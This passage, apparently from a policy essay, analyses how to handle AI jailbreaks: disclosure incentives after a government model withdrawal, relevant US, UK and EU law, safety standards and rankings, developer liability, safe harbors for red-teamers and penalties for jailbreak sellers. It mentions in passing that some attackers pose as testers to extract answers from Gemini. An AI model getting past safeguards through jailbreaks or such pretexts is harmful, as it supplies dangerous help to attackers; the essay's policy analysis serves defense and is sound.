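Publishing a serious jailbreak may now lead the government to withdraw the model, and the finder bears very little of the cost. Suppose publication adds a 1% chance of a three-week withdrawal, which would cost the finder $150 and each of 10 million other users $20. The expected cost is $1.50 to the finder, which would hardly deter a selfish one, and $2 million to everyone else. Pliny the Liberator, who withheld a universal jailbreak in July partly for fear of bans, may have been thinking of other users, or of a future with no strong model available to break.

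The withdrawal made a jailbreak more valuable to anyone who wants a model off the market, whether a competitor or an opponent of AI. They have now seen that reporting one to the right official can get a model withdrawn. There is no sign that this was Amazon's aim. The company had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and Jassy told Bessent that other labs' models worried him too.

Amazon hadn't published its jailbreak either, so a model may be withdrawn even if a jailbreak is reported privately. A researcher who likes the model may therefore tell nobody, which leaves the flaw unfixed.

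The withdrawal also improved the terms for people who report cyber jailbreaks. Anthropic's new channel for Fable 5 requires no nondisclosure agreement, and finders may publish once they have agreed on the timing with the company. They aren't paid, but they keep much of the recognition they would have got from posting the jailbreak. Anthropic is much less open about jailbreaks for biological and chemical weapons, which it still handles under nondisclosure agreements. AI Frontiers attributes the difference to outside pressure.

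### What the law allows

In the United States, jailbreaking a model through your own account is probably not a crime in itself. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who access a computer without authorization or go beyond the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people don't go beyond their access just by using it for a forbidden purpose. A jailbreaker usually breaks the company's terms of use, so the company can close the account or sue. Using a stolen API key can be a crime, and so can using the model's answer to commit fraud.

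Testers have had some legal protection since 2022, when the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But the policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it isn't clear that getting a model to explain a chemical weapon counts as testing computer security.

British law comes closer to covering sellers. Under the Computer Misuse Act, someone who supplies a tool can be imprisoned for up to two years if they intend it to be used in computer crime or believe it is likely to be. That could apply to a jailbreak sold for hacking, but probably not to one sold for writing scam emails.

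Developers have few specific duties. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them against attack and report serious incidents, but sets no minimum level of resistance to jailbreaks. In the United States, an executive order of June 2, 2026 created a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. The administration reportedly finalized the framework in August without publishing it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, and Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate.

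Those tools may not be legal. Export control experts told Reuters that the regulations don't cover remote use, which is how people use AI models. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the June letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

### Standards and rankings

A minimum standard directly addresses displacement because it applies to the leading company's rivals too. It also protects a careful company from losing customers to a careless one. According to CyberScoop, Senator Mark Warner called for Congress to create a system for testing and approving the most advanced models. Anthropic says it wants binding rules that apply equally to all developers of such models.

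The standard is hard to set. AI Village warns that no company could meet a standard of perfect resistance. A standard could require that a universal jailbreak take skilled testers some minimum number of hours to find, but the result would depend on who the testers were and what access they had. CNAS proposes that the government reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and choose a response to match the danger, from a fix to cutting off public access. In June, this process would have shown early on whether weaker models could do the same thing. However, an American standard would not bind foreign developers or recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

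Public rankings cost much less. Business customers can't easily judge a model's safeguards, so without rankings a company gets little credit for good ones. FAR.AI's leaderboard compares jailbreak costs, and the Future of Life Institute's *Summer 2026 Safety Index* grades companies on risk assessment. It gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-.

Attackers can also use rankings to choose which model to try first. This probably helps novices more than experienced attackers, who can find out by trying a few models. A worse problem is that many customers may not care how a model ranks, or may even prefer one that refuses less.

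### Liability

Liability would make developers pay for some of the harm, as American law did with banks. In the example of the $10 million safeguard, a company that expected to pay for a quarter of the harm would break even by adopting it. Courts would struggle to work out that share, because they would have to decide how much a jailbroken answer contributed to an attack and whether the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere.

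Liability can also discourage companies from learning about flaws in their models. Legal scholars cited in AI Frontiers warn that a company's record of a risk might later help someone prove negligence, so the company may prefer not to answer a report. A law could counter this by reducing the liability of companies that fix reported jailbreaks quickly. Some proposals would reduce liability much more broadly. In April 2026 OpenAI testified for SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm from advanced models. Anthropic lobbied against the bill, and OpenAI later backed away from supporting it.

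### Protecting testers and punishing sellers

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue good-faith testers or close their accounts. This lowers r for people who are likely to report what they find. Companies give up little and get free testing in return. The objection is that attackers would claim to be testers, as some already do to get answers from Gemini. A company could limit the promise to people who register beforehand or report their findings within a set time, but registration would again exclude people who want to stay anonymous.

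Penalties for selling jailbreaks would raise r for people who hope to profit. But many sellers live where American and British police can't easily reach them, and the booter studies suggest that customers would soon find other sellers. A ban on all sales would also close 0DIN's bounty program, one of the few that pay people to report what they find. Limiting the offense to sellers who intend or expect criminal use, as the British law does, would avoid this, but prosecutors would have to prove more.
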